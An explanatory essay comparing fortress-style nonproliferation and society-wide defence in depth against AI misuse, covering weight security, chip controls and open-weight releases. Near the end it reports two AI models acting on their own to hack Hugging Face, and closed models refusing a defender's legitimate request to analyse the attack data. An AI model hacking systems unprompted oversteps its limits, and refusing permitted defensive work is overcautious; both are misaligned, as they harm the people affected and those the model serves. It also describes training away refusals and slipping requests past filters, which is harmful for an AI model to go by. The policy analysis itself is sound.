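# Fortress and defence-in-depth strategies against misuse of powerful AI

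## What the two strategies are

People misuse AI when they deliberately use it to cause serious harm, for instance by breaking into the computers that run a power grid or by making a biological weapon. Governments, companies and researchers have proposed two broad strategies against such misuse. A fortress strategy keeps a dangerous capability with one or a few heavily guarded holders, so that attackers never get it. Distributed defence, often called defence in depth, assumes attackers will eventually get the capability. It spreads safeguards among the many people and institutions an attack would have to get past.

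Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the US company Anthropic announced in April 2026, illustrates the choice. It is a general-purpose AI model that is unusually good at finding vulnerabilities, the mistakes in software that let an outsider crash a machine or take it over. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), it had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. The model can also write exploits, the programs that make use of a vulnerability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training left it working overnight and had a complete, working exploit by morning. The model was not trained specifically for this. The skill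 came from general improvements in coding and reasoning that also made the model better at repairing flaws, so a developer cannot easily remove the dangerous skill and keep the useful one.

Under a fortress strategy, the developer would keep such a model on a few well-protected servers. It would either deny the public access or provide access only through filters that block requests for exploits. Governments would try to prevent anyone less careful from building or obtaining an equivalent. The strategy succeeds if nobody ever uses the model for an attack.

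Under distributed defence, the same model is mainly a warning of what attackers will soon have. Software maintainers would look for and fix flaws, and hospitals and power companies would install the fixes. They would also divide their networks so that one compromised machine does not give access to all the others, keep backups offline, and practise restoring them. The strategy succeeds if an attacker with an equally good model gets in less often and does less damage. Anthropic drew on both strategies by withholding the model from general release and giving selected defenders access first.

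Most writers on AI call the fortress strategy "nonproliferation", a term from nuclear arms control, and the defence-in-depth strategy "resilience". The AI policy researcher Helen Toner contrasts the two in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan do the same in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), where they write that nonproliferation "relies on a single chokepoint" while resilience "distributes defenses across society". All three favour resilience, and the phrase about a chokepoint is partly an argument for it, since a fortress strategy can use several barriers.

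Both strategies are about misuse by people. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, separates malicious use from malfunctions, which include AI systems escaping human control, and from systemic risks such as job losses. Toner draws a similar line. She is much less confident that societies could adapt to machines more capable than themselves, because they have long experience of adapting to new tools in the hands of bad actors but none of adapting to such machines. She also leaves out the rivalry between great powers over the most advanced AI, but states still count as possible attackers, since hackers with links to governments already use AI models in their operations.

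### What a fortress has to guard

An AI model consists largely of its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run and alter the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through the developer's service, such as a chat application. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Some arrangements fall in between, such as when developers of closed models let customers adapt a model without giving them the weights.

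The difference matters for misuse because safeguards on a closed model stay under the developer's control. The developer can refuse a request, watch for suspicious patterns, close an account, or fix a weakness for all users at once. Someone who has downloaded a model can retrain it to drop its refusals and then use it offline without monitoring. The developer also can't take the weights back. A hosting site can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but other copies survive.

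A fortress can therefore have millions of users, provided that they cannot get at the dangerous capability. It has to protect the weights from theft, protect its service from misuse by customers, and stop outsiders from building an equivalent model. These tasks match the three pillars on which, as Toner describes it, advocates of nonproliferation rest their case: information security for the weights, safeguards that keep a model from helping with attacks, and "compute security", which means tracking advanced chips so that they do not reach the wrong hands.

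A frontier model is one of the most capable models existing at a given time, so the frontier moves as models improve. But a model skilled enough to help a novice attack a power grid will be just as dangerous three years later, when its skill is ordinary, unless the grid has changed. Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the most capable models ("frontier targets") from those aimed at a set level of skill ("fixed-capability targets"). She puts hacking and biological weapons in the fixed-capability group. To prevent misuse by restriction alone, a fortress has to keep restricting a dangerous level of skill after the frontier has passed it.

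### The steps of an attack

Someone with a capable model must still take further steps to carry out an attack. Computer security specialists have long described an intrusion as a chain of steps, which Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin called a "kill chain" in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, a paper from Lockheed Martin. The attacker must complete every step, so a defender can try to block whichever one they can. The same approach works for biological attacks. The table divides both kinds of attack into six steps, though real attackers may repeat some or take them in another order.

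| Step | Cyberattack | Biological attack | Who can stop or limit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get the capability | Gain use of a model that finds and exploits flaws | Gain use of a model that gives expert biological help | AI developers, chip suppliers, governments |
| Plan | Choose a target and study it | Choose a method and a target | Police and intelligence services; possible targets that reveal less about themselves |
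| Obtain materials or entry | Break into the network | Acquire biological material and equipment | Network operators; companies that sell synthetic DNA |
| Strike | Steal data or disable systems | Release the pathogen | Operators who isolate infected machines; doctors and laboratories that spot early cases |
| Spread of harm | Other services that depend on the system fail | Infection passes between people | Operators of backup systems; public health agencies |
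| Recovery | Rebuild from clean copies | Treat the sick and protect the rest | Repair teams; hospitals, vaccine makers, holders of stockpiles |

The fortress strategy applies to the first row, and distributed defence applies to the other five. The first two rows overlap slightly, because an attacker who relies on a closed model has to keep returning to it while planning, and the developer has another chance to notice each time. The developer loses that chance once the attacker has the weights.

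*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the strategies more precisely, by when they intervene. It traces harm through five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, a user does something dangerous with it, an initial harm follows, and that harm causes wider damage. Measures that act on the first two stages are "capability-modifying". Later measures are "adaptation", which reduces the expected damage without changing which capabilities exist or who has them. A safeguard can therefore be classified by whether it would still help if the attacker already had the model, as a hospital's offline backup would but a chatbot's filter would not.

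Bernardi and colleagues give the example of a criminal who uses AI to write spear phishing messages, emails tailored to trick a particular employee into giving away access. The company can make its staff's names and contact details harder to find, which they class as avoidance. It can also train staff to recognise such emails and let only a few employees open the most sensitive files. These measures are defence, because the attempt still happens but is less likely to succeed. If the criminal gets in anyway, the company might have a remedy, such as false documents it left among the real ones so that a foreign buyer cannot trust what it has bought. The company can do all of this without knowing which model wrote the email.

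DNA screening is harder to classify. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a requested sequence comes from a dangerous pathogen and whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. By the test of Bernardi and colleagues, this is distributed defence, although it resembles a fortress, because it restricts access to a material and works the same way whether the customer got help from an AI model, a textbook or a colleague. Kapoor and Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, draw on the fact that biological attacks depend on materials, specialised equipment and practical know-how that information alone does not supply. Defenders can target those needs now, without controlling AI development.

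What all these later measures are meant to produce is resilience, which Bengio and colleagues define as a society's capacity to resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it and adapt afterwards. The four verbs do separate work:

- To resist is to make a shock less likely or less severe before it comes. Requiring a second proof of identity at login does this, and so does DNA screening.
- To absorb is to keep vital functions going during the shock, for example by cutting off infected parts of a network while backup systems carry the load.
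- To recover is to restore normal function afterwards, from offline backups or from stocks of vaccines and medical equipment.
- To adapt is to change things so that the next shock does less harm, as when organisations report incidents and others learn from them.

Definitions of resilience differ mainly on whether to include work done before harm begins. Some authors use the word only for what happens once harm has begun, which would leave out DNA screening and the repair of software flaws. The wider definition fits the debate about AI better, because much of what opponents of nonproliferation want to fund is work done before any attack. Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how well most of the measures it covers work against harms from AI.

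### Two meanings of "defence in depth"

The phrase "defence in depth" began as a military term for giving ground slowly through successive positions instead of relying on one front line. In computer security it usually means several layers of protection around one organisation. The standard illustration is a fortress. ISACA, a professional association for people who audit and secure computer systems, describes a medieval castle where an intruder who crosses the moat still faces walls, gatehouses, guards and locked doors before reaching the king.

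Writers on catastrophic risk use "defence in depth" for something much larger. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers that protect humanity as a whole. Prevention keeps a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from growing to a global scale, and resilience, in a narrower sense than the one above, keeps it from killing everyone. The paper mentions restricting access to dangerous information as one form of prevention, so in this usage a fortress is part of the outermost layer of defence in depth rather than an alternative to it. Bengio and colleagues also use the term broadly, for technical, organisational and societal measures together, and apply it both to the filters around a single AI system and to the preparedness of a whole society.

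Two people can therefore both endorse defence in depth and disagree about whether anyone should be allowed to download a powerful model. It helps to separate the question of how many barriers an attack must pass from the question of how many parties hold the dangerous capability or the duty to defend against it. Layered safeguards address the first question, and distributed defence addresses the second.

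| | Few parties | Many parties |
|---|---|---|
| **One main barrier** | Meta's Llama model in early 2023, available to researchers on request | An open-weight model with only its trained refusals to protect it |
| **Several barriers** | A closed model behind guarded servers, account checks and filters | Defences against a biological attack, from DNA suppliers to hospitals |

Bernardi and colleagues note that Llama leaked online one week after Meta made it available to researchers. No one had to break into Meta, because the barrier was Meta's decision about whom to trust with a copy. After the leak, no one could control how many people had the model. The same is true of an open-weight model from the day it is released. Its refusals may stop a casual user, but a determined one can train them away, and then no safeguard is left unless the developer also kept dangerous material out of the training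 data.

A closed model is protected by several barriers, like a castle. An attacker has to get an account, word requests so that they get past the filters, and avoid being noticed. These barriers apply only to people who use the model through the company's service. Someone who steals a copy of the weights bypasses both the account check and the filters, so an attack may face fewer safeguards than the company lists.

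Different organisations run biological defences. If a DNA supplier fails to spot a dangerous order, a laboratory may still identify the outbreak, and a health agency may still contain it. The added protection depends on whether the safeguards fail for separate reasons or for a shared one.

The number of parties who hold a capability can differ from the number who must defend against it. Only a small group had Mythos Preview, but the flaws it found were in software used all over the world. The people who maintain that software had to fix each flaw, and then everyone who uses the software had to install the fix.

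## The case for keeping dangerous AI in a few guarded places

Advocates of a fortress strategy argue that some capabilities would let a small group kill thousands of people or more. If enough people get such a capability, a few of them will use it, and defenders cannot count on stopping every attempt. Advocates conclude that governments and companies have to keep the capability away from would-be attackers. Critics can challenge each step, and the argument is stronger for biological weapons than for most cyberattacks.

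### A vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom put the argument in its most general form. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or moderately harmful). A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

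Bostrom's main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical world in which anyone could cause a nuclear explosion by sending an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are both hard to produce. In the hypothetical world, a government could suppress the idea for a while, but physicists elsewhere would rediscover it, and people would still have plenty of glass and batteries even if the government confiscated some. He expects that attackers would destroy many cities.

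Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives. A few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. By devastation, Bostrom means something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. An attack that killed thousands would fall far below that threshold, so someone can reject the hypothesis and still think a fortress is worth building.

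Bostrom judges whether a technology is destructive enough to threaten civilisation by how much harm it can do and how easy it is to use. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, civilisation would probably last only a few years. Biology is the strongest case because pathogens reproduce themselves. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) cites Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that, with limited expertise, killed 13 people and injured more than 5,000 by releasing sarin gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. The paper argues that AI could give a similar group the expertise the cult lacked. It also notes that some models without biological safeguards already beat experts on many virology tests, though such tests measure knowledge,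 which is only part of what an attacker needs.

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would be willing to destroy civilisation. If the rate were exactly one in a million, a group of 100 randomly chosen people with access to a dangerous capability would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, while a group of 100 million would include about 100. The rate is a guess, but the motive is real, since Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

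Bostrom calculates that shrinking the residual through deterrence or better mental health care would help surprisingly little against a true black ball. Nobody knows in advance how many willing attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. It could be one or a million. Halving the number of willing people saves civilisation only if the number needed lies between the old total and the new one. A halving covers about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the number needed is equally likely to fall in any of three to six orders of magnitude, halving removes about 5 to 10 percent of the risk, which fits Bostrom's own estimate. By the same arithmetic, a fortress that merely halves the number of people with the capability is nearly useless against a black ball, while one that cuts it from millions to hundreds helps a great deal. For smaller attacks, each of which adds its own harm, halving the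 number of attackers would roughly halve the damage.

Few dispute that defences will sometimes fail. If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is about 63 percent. It is harder to say how much harm one success would do. Hendrycks and colleagues want technologies that favour defenders to spread widely. They would restrict a technology only if it favours attackers and can cause catastrophic harm, and they call the cases in between debatable. They place pathogens in the restricted category because developing a cure takes much longer than releasing a disease. They also include attacks on power and water systems, since operators often leave flaws unrepaired for years. Some operators cannot stop a plant to install a fix, and others depend on software from companies that no longer exist. But Hendrycks and colleagues grant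 that frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser, can withstand attacks much better. This part of the argument therefore does not justify restricting every model that can hack.

Bostrom gives the fortress argument the least support at its last step, from unreliable defences to preventing access. He calls censorship "at best a stopgap measure", because others can rediscover what one government hides. Restricting materials works only if they are scarce. The general protections he identifies are far more drastic: policing that can stop almost any individual in advance, and global institutions that can compel states. He describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and estimates that it would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output. He does not say whether the world should build it. He also leaves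 open whether the vulnerable world hypothesis is true, although he thinks nobody should feel confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, doubts that technology is making easy nukes more likely and warns against relying too much on governance.

Advocates of the fortress can argue that it is much less intrusive than the Panopticon. If a dangerous capability exists only inside a few companies, guarding those companies can replace watching everyone. Bostrom favours a limited version of this for biology, in which a few closely monitored firms would make DNA for customers who would otherwise buy their own machines. He also values delay, because protective technologies may arrive in the meantime.

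### Chips, weights and safeguards

Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Wang (an AI entrepreneur) turn the general argument into a programme. They expect the great powers to restrain one another by threatening to sabotage each other's most dangerous AI projects. Nonproliferation is aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorists and small pariah states, which are harder to deter. It relies on the three pillars that Toner describes, starting with chips.

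Governments would track every advanced AI chip to stop rogue actors from building a model. A seller would apply for a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Buyers with a good record might not need a licence but would still report every resale or move. Inspectors would visit data centres, cameras that reveal tampering would monitor the chips between visits, and satellite images would expose undeclared sites. Officials would also verify that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips.

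AI chips could be designed to be harder to use if smuggled. A chip can estimate its position from the time signals take to travel between it and several known landmarks. The estimate is accurate to within tens or hundreds of kilometres, which is usually enough to identify the country, and a chip in the wrong country could shut itself down. Manufacturers could also make chips that need regular cryptographic permission to keep working, or that connect only to approved chips, so that smugglers could not assemble a large cluster. Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures to reduce the number of working chips that smugglers end up with, though they do not expect any of them to be perfect.

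They want AI companies to be able to protect model weights from well-resourced terrorist groups and from employees who might leak a model out of conviction, but not from the world's most capable states. Blocking every way a superpower could get the weights could take years. It would also drive away foreign talent, since by their account a double-digit percentage of researchers at most US AI companies are Chinese nationals. They think publishing the weights of a model that can help make weapons of mass destruction may be far worse than losing them to a rival superpower, because terrorists are much more likely to use such weapons. They therefore propose an international ban on releasing the weights of any model with the skill of an expert virologist.

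Someone who can't build or steal a model might ask one for help. Developers can train models to refuse, filter both requests and answers, and add "circuit breakers" that interrupt a model when its internal processing turns to weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. An attacker could automate that many attempts, so identity checks also matter, because a company that knows its customers can ban one who keeps trying. Verified scientists could have fuller access, and Anthropic has an arrangement of this kind. According to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's own assessment, Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models have identical weights. Fable 5 has broader filters and is sold to the public, while Mythos 5 is available by invitation only.

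A customer can also use a model's answers to train an imitation, a technique called distillation. Anthropic now shortens and paraphrases some of Fable 5's reasoning text so that imitations learn less from it. According to rud.is, when the company tested this defence by training models on such transcripts, it clearly reduced their gains in coding and hacking, but results in biology were mixed.

### What guarding the weights demands

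*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the US research organisation RAND, provides the usual standard for measuring weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, industry and AI companies and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Attackers have used the vast majority of them in the real world. One method requires only a $180 USB cable that gives an outsider full control of a computer. RAND also defined five security levels, based on which attackers a system at each level should withstand.

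| Level | Attackers it should withstand | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a record of who had access |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers, never on staff devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Staff reach the weights only through software that hinders copying; two independent security layers |
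| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

Defenders have a natural advantage because the weights of a frontier model fill terabytes. If hardware limits an outgoing connection to one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than eleven days to copy a single terabyte. But a weakness elsewhere can still undo excellent network security, for example if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a less protected machine.

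RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the higher levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of people with access to the weights to the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or unworkable. RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

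Two years later, Anthropic says its protections cover cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies. As rud.is reports, it excludes sophisticated insiders and state hackers who combine previously unknown flaws, and says that no frontier developer is protected against them. By RAND's definitions this is roughly SL3, with a gap in protection against the most skilled insiders. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that the whole industry reach about SL4 once models can replace the scarce experts needed to design a new biological weapon. The company does not promise to reach that level regardless of what its competitors do. It argues that if careful developers stopped to improve their protections, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it had launched more speculative "moonshot" security research.

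This comes fairly close to the modest goal that Hendrycks and colleagues set. But that goal is getting harder to meet, because AI also helps thieves. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) says that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored operations and individual attackers. A company that wants to keep out criminals may soon need defences that RAND designed against states. Anthropic also expects weight theft to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes by tightening identity checks and making distillation harder.

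The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit founded in 2025, is trying to make the highest security level available by 2028 or 2029. It drew on security staff from several AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) assumes an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion. Developers would keep the weights in "enclaves", each inside one building and on a network with no outside connection. Only approved and signed code would run there, and staff would carry large amounts of data between sites on encrypted physical media. These rules could prevent developers from training one model across several data centres, as some do now. Thiergart and colleagues also don't know whether private companies can vet staff well enough without the government.

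The case for a fortress mainly concerns a company that uses its best models for its own research. A model that serves millions of customers has to be online, and RAND thought developers needed more research before they could offer a public service at SL5. For now, a company that built the most secure version of the fortress would have to give up serving the public, and with it the revenue that funds the security.

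Guarding the weights also leaves the knowledge of how to make them unprotected. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues apply the RAND approach to research ideas in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) and find them harder to protect than weights. An engineer can give away an important idea in a short conversation or a few lines of code. Protecting ideas from the most capable states could require isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would make it hard for companies to do good research. A rival who has the ideas still needs chips to use them, so the weaker the secrecy, the more the fortress strategy depends on controlling chips.

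### Why release is different

A developer can publish a closed model's weights later but cannot recall weights already published, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "irreversibly proliferated". Nobody can be sure before release what a model will help people do, because users discover new abilities and ways around refusals for months afterwards. Waiting is therefore valuable when developers are unsure how dangerous a model is, even if the model eventually proves harmless.

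Anthropic's September report is evidence that developers of closed models use the control they keep. It covers malicious cyber operations between December 2025 and August 2026 that used the company's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. In each case, Anthropic disrupted the activity and strengthened its safeguards. However, the operations had begun before anyone noticed them, and the report can include only misuse that Anthropic detected.

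Monitoring can also fail for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that Anthropic's biological filters did not run on traffic from outside contractors between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had this unfiltered access. According to rud.is, the setting that disabled the filters also stopped the system from recording what they would have caught. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. Supervision was much weaker than Anthropic had intended, but the company could still check for misuse afterwards, which no one could have done if the contractors had been running downloaded copies of the model.

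Advocates of this argument sometimes overlook one of its limits. RAND points out that securing copies of a model has no value once the model is public, and the same is largely true once anyone publishes an equally capable one. Delaying release keeps the choice open only as long as other developers also wait, and meanwhile it withholds the model from people who would use it for defence or medicine. The case against release is therefore strongest for the first model with a new and dangerous skill.

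### Chips as the scarce material

The obvious objection is that nuclear nonproliferation could rely on controlling weapons-grade uranium, which is rare, physical and difficult to make. Model weights are a file, so someone who steals one copy can make any number of copies, while someone who steals enough uranium for one bomb can build only one. On this view, AI resembles the glass and batteries in the "easy nukes" thought experiment, and we can learn little from the nuclear record about whether a fortress would work.

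Hendrycks and colleagues answer that AI does depend on a scarce material, advanced chips. Few companies can make them, making them is about as intricate as enriching uranium, and most of them sit in large data centres. Governments can therefore count and inspect chips, which they cannot do with algorithms. Chips also largely determine what a developer can build. The paper cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the computing power used for a model and its results on standard tests. Hendrycks and colleagues add that rivals have cooperated on such controls before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear and chemical material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it.

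Chip controls can limit who trains a frontier model, but not who uses one. RAND cites an estimate of $78 million for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, compared with less than half a cent for producing about 750 words with it. A group with a stolen or downloaded model needs only enough chips to run it, which is far fewer than training requires. Chip controls therefore protect against people who must build the capability themselves, and this protection weakens each year as the cost of reaching any given level of skill falls. Chips also have many more legitimate buyers than weapons-grade uranium, so inspectors would have to find a few dangerous uses among a vast number of ordinary ones.

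Even with uranium, secrecy delayed a determined state only briefly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb four years after the United States, with help from spies, and according to Bostrom it would have needed only another year or two without them. Yet more than seventy years later only nine states had nuclear weapons, and no terrorist group is known ever to have had one. Hendrycks and colleagues want the same limited spread for AI. But nuclear weapons require a material that a group could not copy, while containing AI would depend on nobody leaking or publishing the weights.

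## The case for spreading defence across society

In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan warn that a fortress of this kind is brittle, because a single breakthrough in cheap training could undo it. Attackers could then build a dangerous model themselves, without stealing one or getting past a company's filters. Defences such as offline backups would work as well as before, so the damage would be worst in a country that had neglected them and relied on the fortress.

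Even if a fortress has several barriers, cheap training would get round them all at once. Guarded weights, filters and identity checks protect only the models of companies that use them, and chip controls work only while training needs a great many chips. Training may become that cheap without a breakthrough, because costs have been falling for years. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on computing to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of that. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models using more computing power than GPT-3 had needed.

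Kapoor and Narayanan also expect that governments would have to keep tightening the fortress. They regard chip export controls as a modest measure and accept that testing models before release could give defenders more time. But to stop a capability from spreading permanently, a government would have to restrict open-weight models and even customers' access to capable closed ones. They ask where advocates of nonproliferation would stop, and whether they would also limit researchers' movement between countries. Governments did not have to rebuild the nuclear regime every few years, but each new digital technology with dangerous uses could require another set of controls. This objection is much weaker against a fortress meant to gain only a few months.

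Some official and expert opinion has also moved towards spreading defence across society. In June 2026, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a warning. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from it that the agencies no longer think anyone can restrict powerful hacking capabilities to well-meaning people. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) made societal resilience a separate pillar of safety research because growing numbers of incidents showed that prevention alone was not enough.

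### Why the defences belong outside the model

The argument goes back to *AI as Normal Technology*, which Kapoor and Narayanan published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They claim that developers cannot train a model to refuse all misuse, because whether a task is harmful depends on facts the model often lacks. A criminal planning a phishing attack might ask for a summary of someone's social media posts and then for a persuasive email, but honest marketers ask for the same things. Only the criminal's own software, which combines the answers, reveals the purpose. To avoid helping the criminal, the model would have to refuse every such request, which would make it useless to the marketers.

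Proponents of spreading defence across society conclude that the main defences have to be in the systems that attackers target. Email providers can filter suspicious messages, browsers can block fraudulent websites, and operating systems can limit what an intruder can do with a stolen password. Defenders developed all of these against human criminals and can strengthen them against criminals who use AI.

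The argument is convincing for phishing but less so for biology. A request for help making a virus more contagious is alarming in itself, so a developer can refuse it without knowing much about the person asking. A few scientists have good reasons to ask, but the developer can verify them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that refusals hinder casual attackers.

Their essay takes its title from the view that AI will resemble earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, with gradual effects that people can manage. Much of what they recommend would be useful even if this view is wrong, including early warning systems, incident reporting, legal protection for security researchers and help for defenders who adopt AI. But they think the open release of models would strengthen resilience if AI is a normal technology, and could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They recommend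 pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course. One critical reply, *AI is not normal technology*, rejects their premise but allows that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that slowing down the defenders is even more dangerous if AI is abnormally powerful.

### Avoid, defend, remedy

Bernardi and colleagues apply three kinds of measure to phishing: avoidance, defence and remedy. The same three also help in planning for much larger attacks, where avoidance includes making attackers expect punishment as well as making an attack harder to attempt.

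Suppose a terrorist group uses an AI model to attack a city's electricity supply. State-level hackers have already cut power in Ukrainian cities without AI. To avoid the attack, governments can agree to track and prosecute such groups across borders, and they can get better at spotting intruders in power companies' networks. To defend against the attack, the grid operator can use AI to find and repair flaws in its own software. It can also exchange warnings with other operators, so that a method that worked against one does not work against the next. If the power fails anyway, hospitals can run on backup generators while engineers restart the grid using a rehearsed procedure. Compensation can then spread the cost so that a few firms do not bear all of it.

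The effects of these measures multiply. Expected damage is the number of attempts, times the share that succeed, times the average damage per success. With invented figures of 20 attempts a year, a 10 percent success rate and $50 million of damage per success, the expected loss is $100 million a year. If avoidance halves the attempts, defence halves the success rate and remedy halves the damage per success, the loss falls to $12.5 million a year, even though no single measure is very effective. The real gain could be smaller, since the threat of prison may mainly discourage unskilled attackers, and the remaining attackers would succeed more often.

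Bernardi and colleagues use "resilience" to mean a society's capacity to keep spotting new risks, choosing responses, putting them in place and checking whether they help. A companion essay, *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI*, compares it with road safety. Thanks to seat belts, airbags, speed limits and campaigns against drink-driving, road deaths began to fall around 1970 even as the number of vehicles kept growing. The comparison shows that a society can make a dangerous technology much safer without restricting who has it. But it makes the strategy look stronger than it is, because attackers look for whatever the defenders missed, which has no equivalent in road accidents. Motorists also had decades to adapt, while attackers may get a new AI capability within months.

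### Defence without a central guard

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, adds a political reason to spread defence widely. He wants people to speed up technology, but to favour the kinds that help defenders more than attackers and that do not give more power to a central authority. He first set out this view in "My techno-optimism", an essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. He developed it in *d/acc* (2025), short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration".

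Buterin explains the idea by describing what goes wrong if people drop one part of it. If they speed up technology without favouring defence, attacks become easy, and people either suffer a catastrophe or submit to a protector who stays in charge permanently. If they favour defence but leave it to a central authority, everyone depends on that authority's judgement. His example is the World Health Organization, which took years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. If they try to hold technology back, whoever cheats gets ahead. He counts nuclear nonproliferation as a success so far, but does not think holding technology back can work forever.

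Buterin imagines how this would work in a pandemic in 2042. Many buildings already filter their air, and people carry pocket testers that can detect the new virus a day after scientists sequence it. Clinics anywhere can soon make a vaccine from published instructions. About 60 percent of people wear a mask when their tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected. Because the filters have already slowed the virus, this partial compliance is enough that each case infects fewer than one other person on average, and the outbreak dies out without any government compelling people to act. But Buterin assumes that cheap devices and new habits were in place before the virus appeared.

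The objection that Buterin found most compelling is also about time. AI safety researchers told him that machines far more capable than people might be only a few years away, which would leave too little time to build these defences, so governments also had to slow the danger down. He would begin by making those who use, supply or develop AI legally liable. If that were not enough, he would support a "soft pause" that cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would run only with weekly permission from three international bodies, and the permission would cover every chip or none, so nobody could exempt their own. Buterin, a leading champion of decentralised defence, would keep this measure in reserve against runaway AI rather than misuse, but it relies on much the same device that Hendrycks and colleagues want built into chips.

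### Do open-weight models add defenders?

Many technology companies now argue that open-weight models are a form of distributed defence. In July, 76 companies issued Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), and more than 200 organisations have since signed it, including Google, Meta and OpenAI. The signatories concede that developers lose control of released weights, but argue that defenders need models of comparable ability because attackers already use advanced AI. They say that more teams with such models would find and fix more flaws, and that relying on a few closed models would create "single points of failure", which could break in ways that outsiders cannot detect.

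A recent incident supports part of this argument. According to Cybersecurity Dive, two OpenAI models, acting on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. When its staff gave the attack data to closed models, the models refused to analyse it, apparently because the request looked like preparation for an attack. GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model that Hugging Face could run on its own servers, analysed the data and recommended defences. The filters that a fortress depends on had blocked a defender during an emergency. The developers of the closed models could have prevented this by giving Hugging Face fuller access, but only if they had arranged it before the attack.

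Open weights also suit defenders who cannot send private code to another company. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) describes how they can run an open-weight model locally to sort through possible flaws or draft repairs. They save the developer's fees but have to pay for computing, engineers and checks on the results. A cheap model that raises many false alarms can cost more in staff time than it saves. A small hospital with nobody to run a model therefore gains little from being free to download one. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes possessing a capability from having protection in place, and leaves open whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders more.

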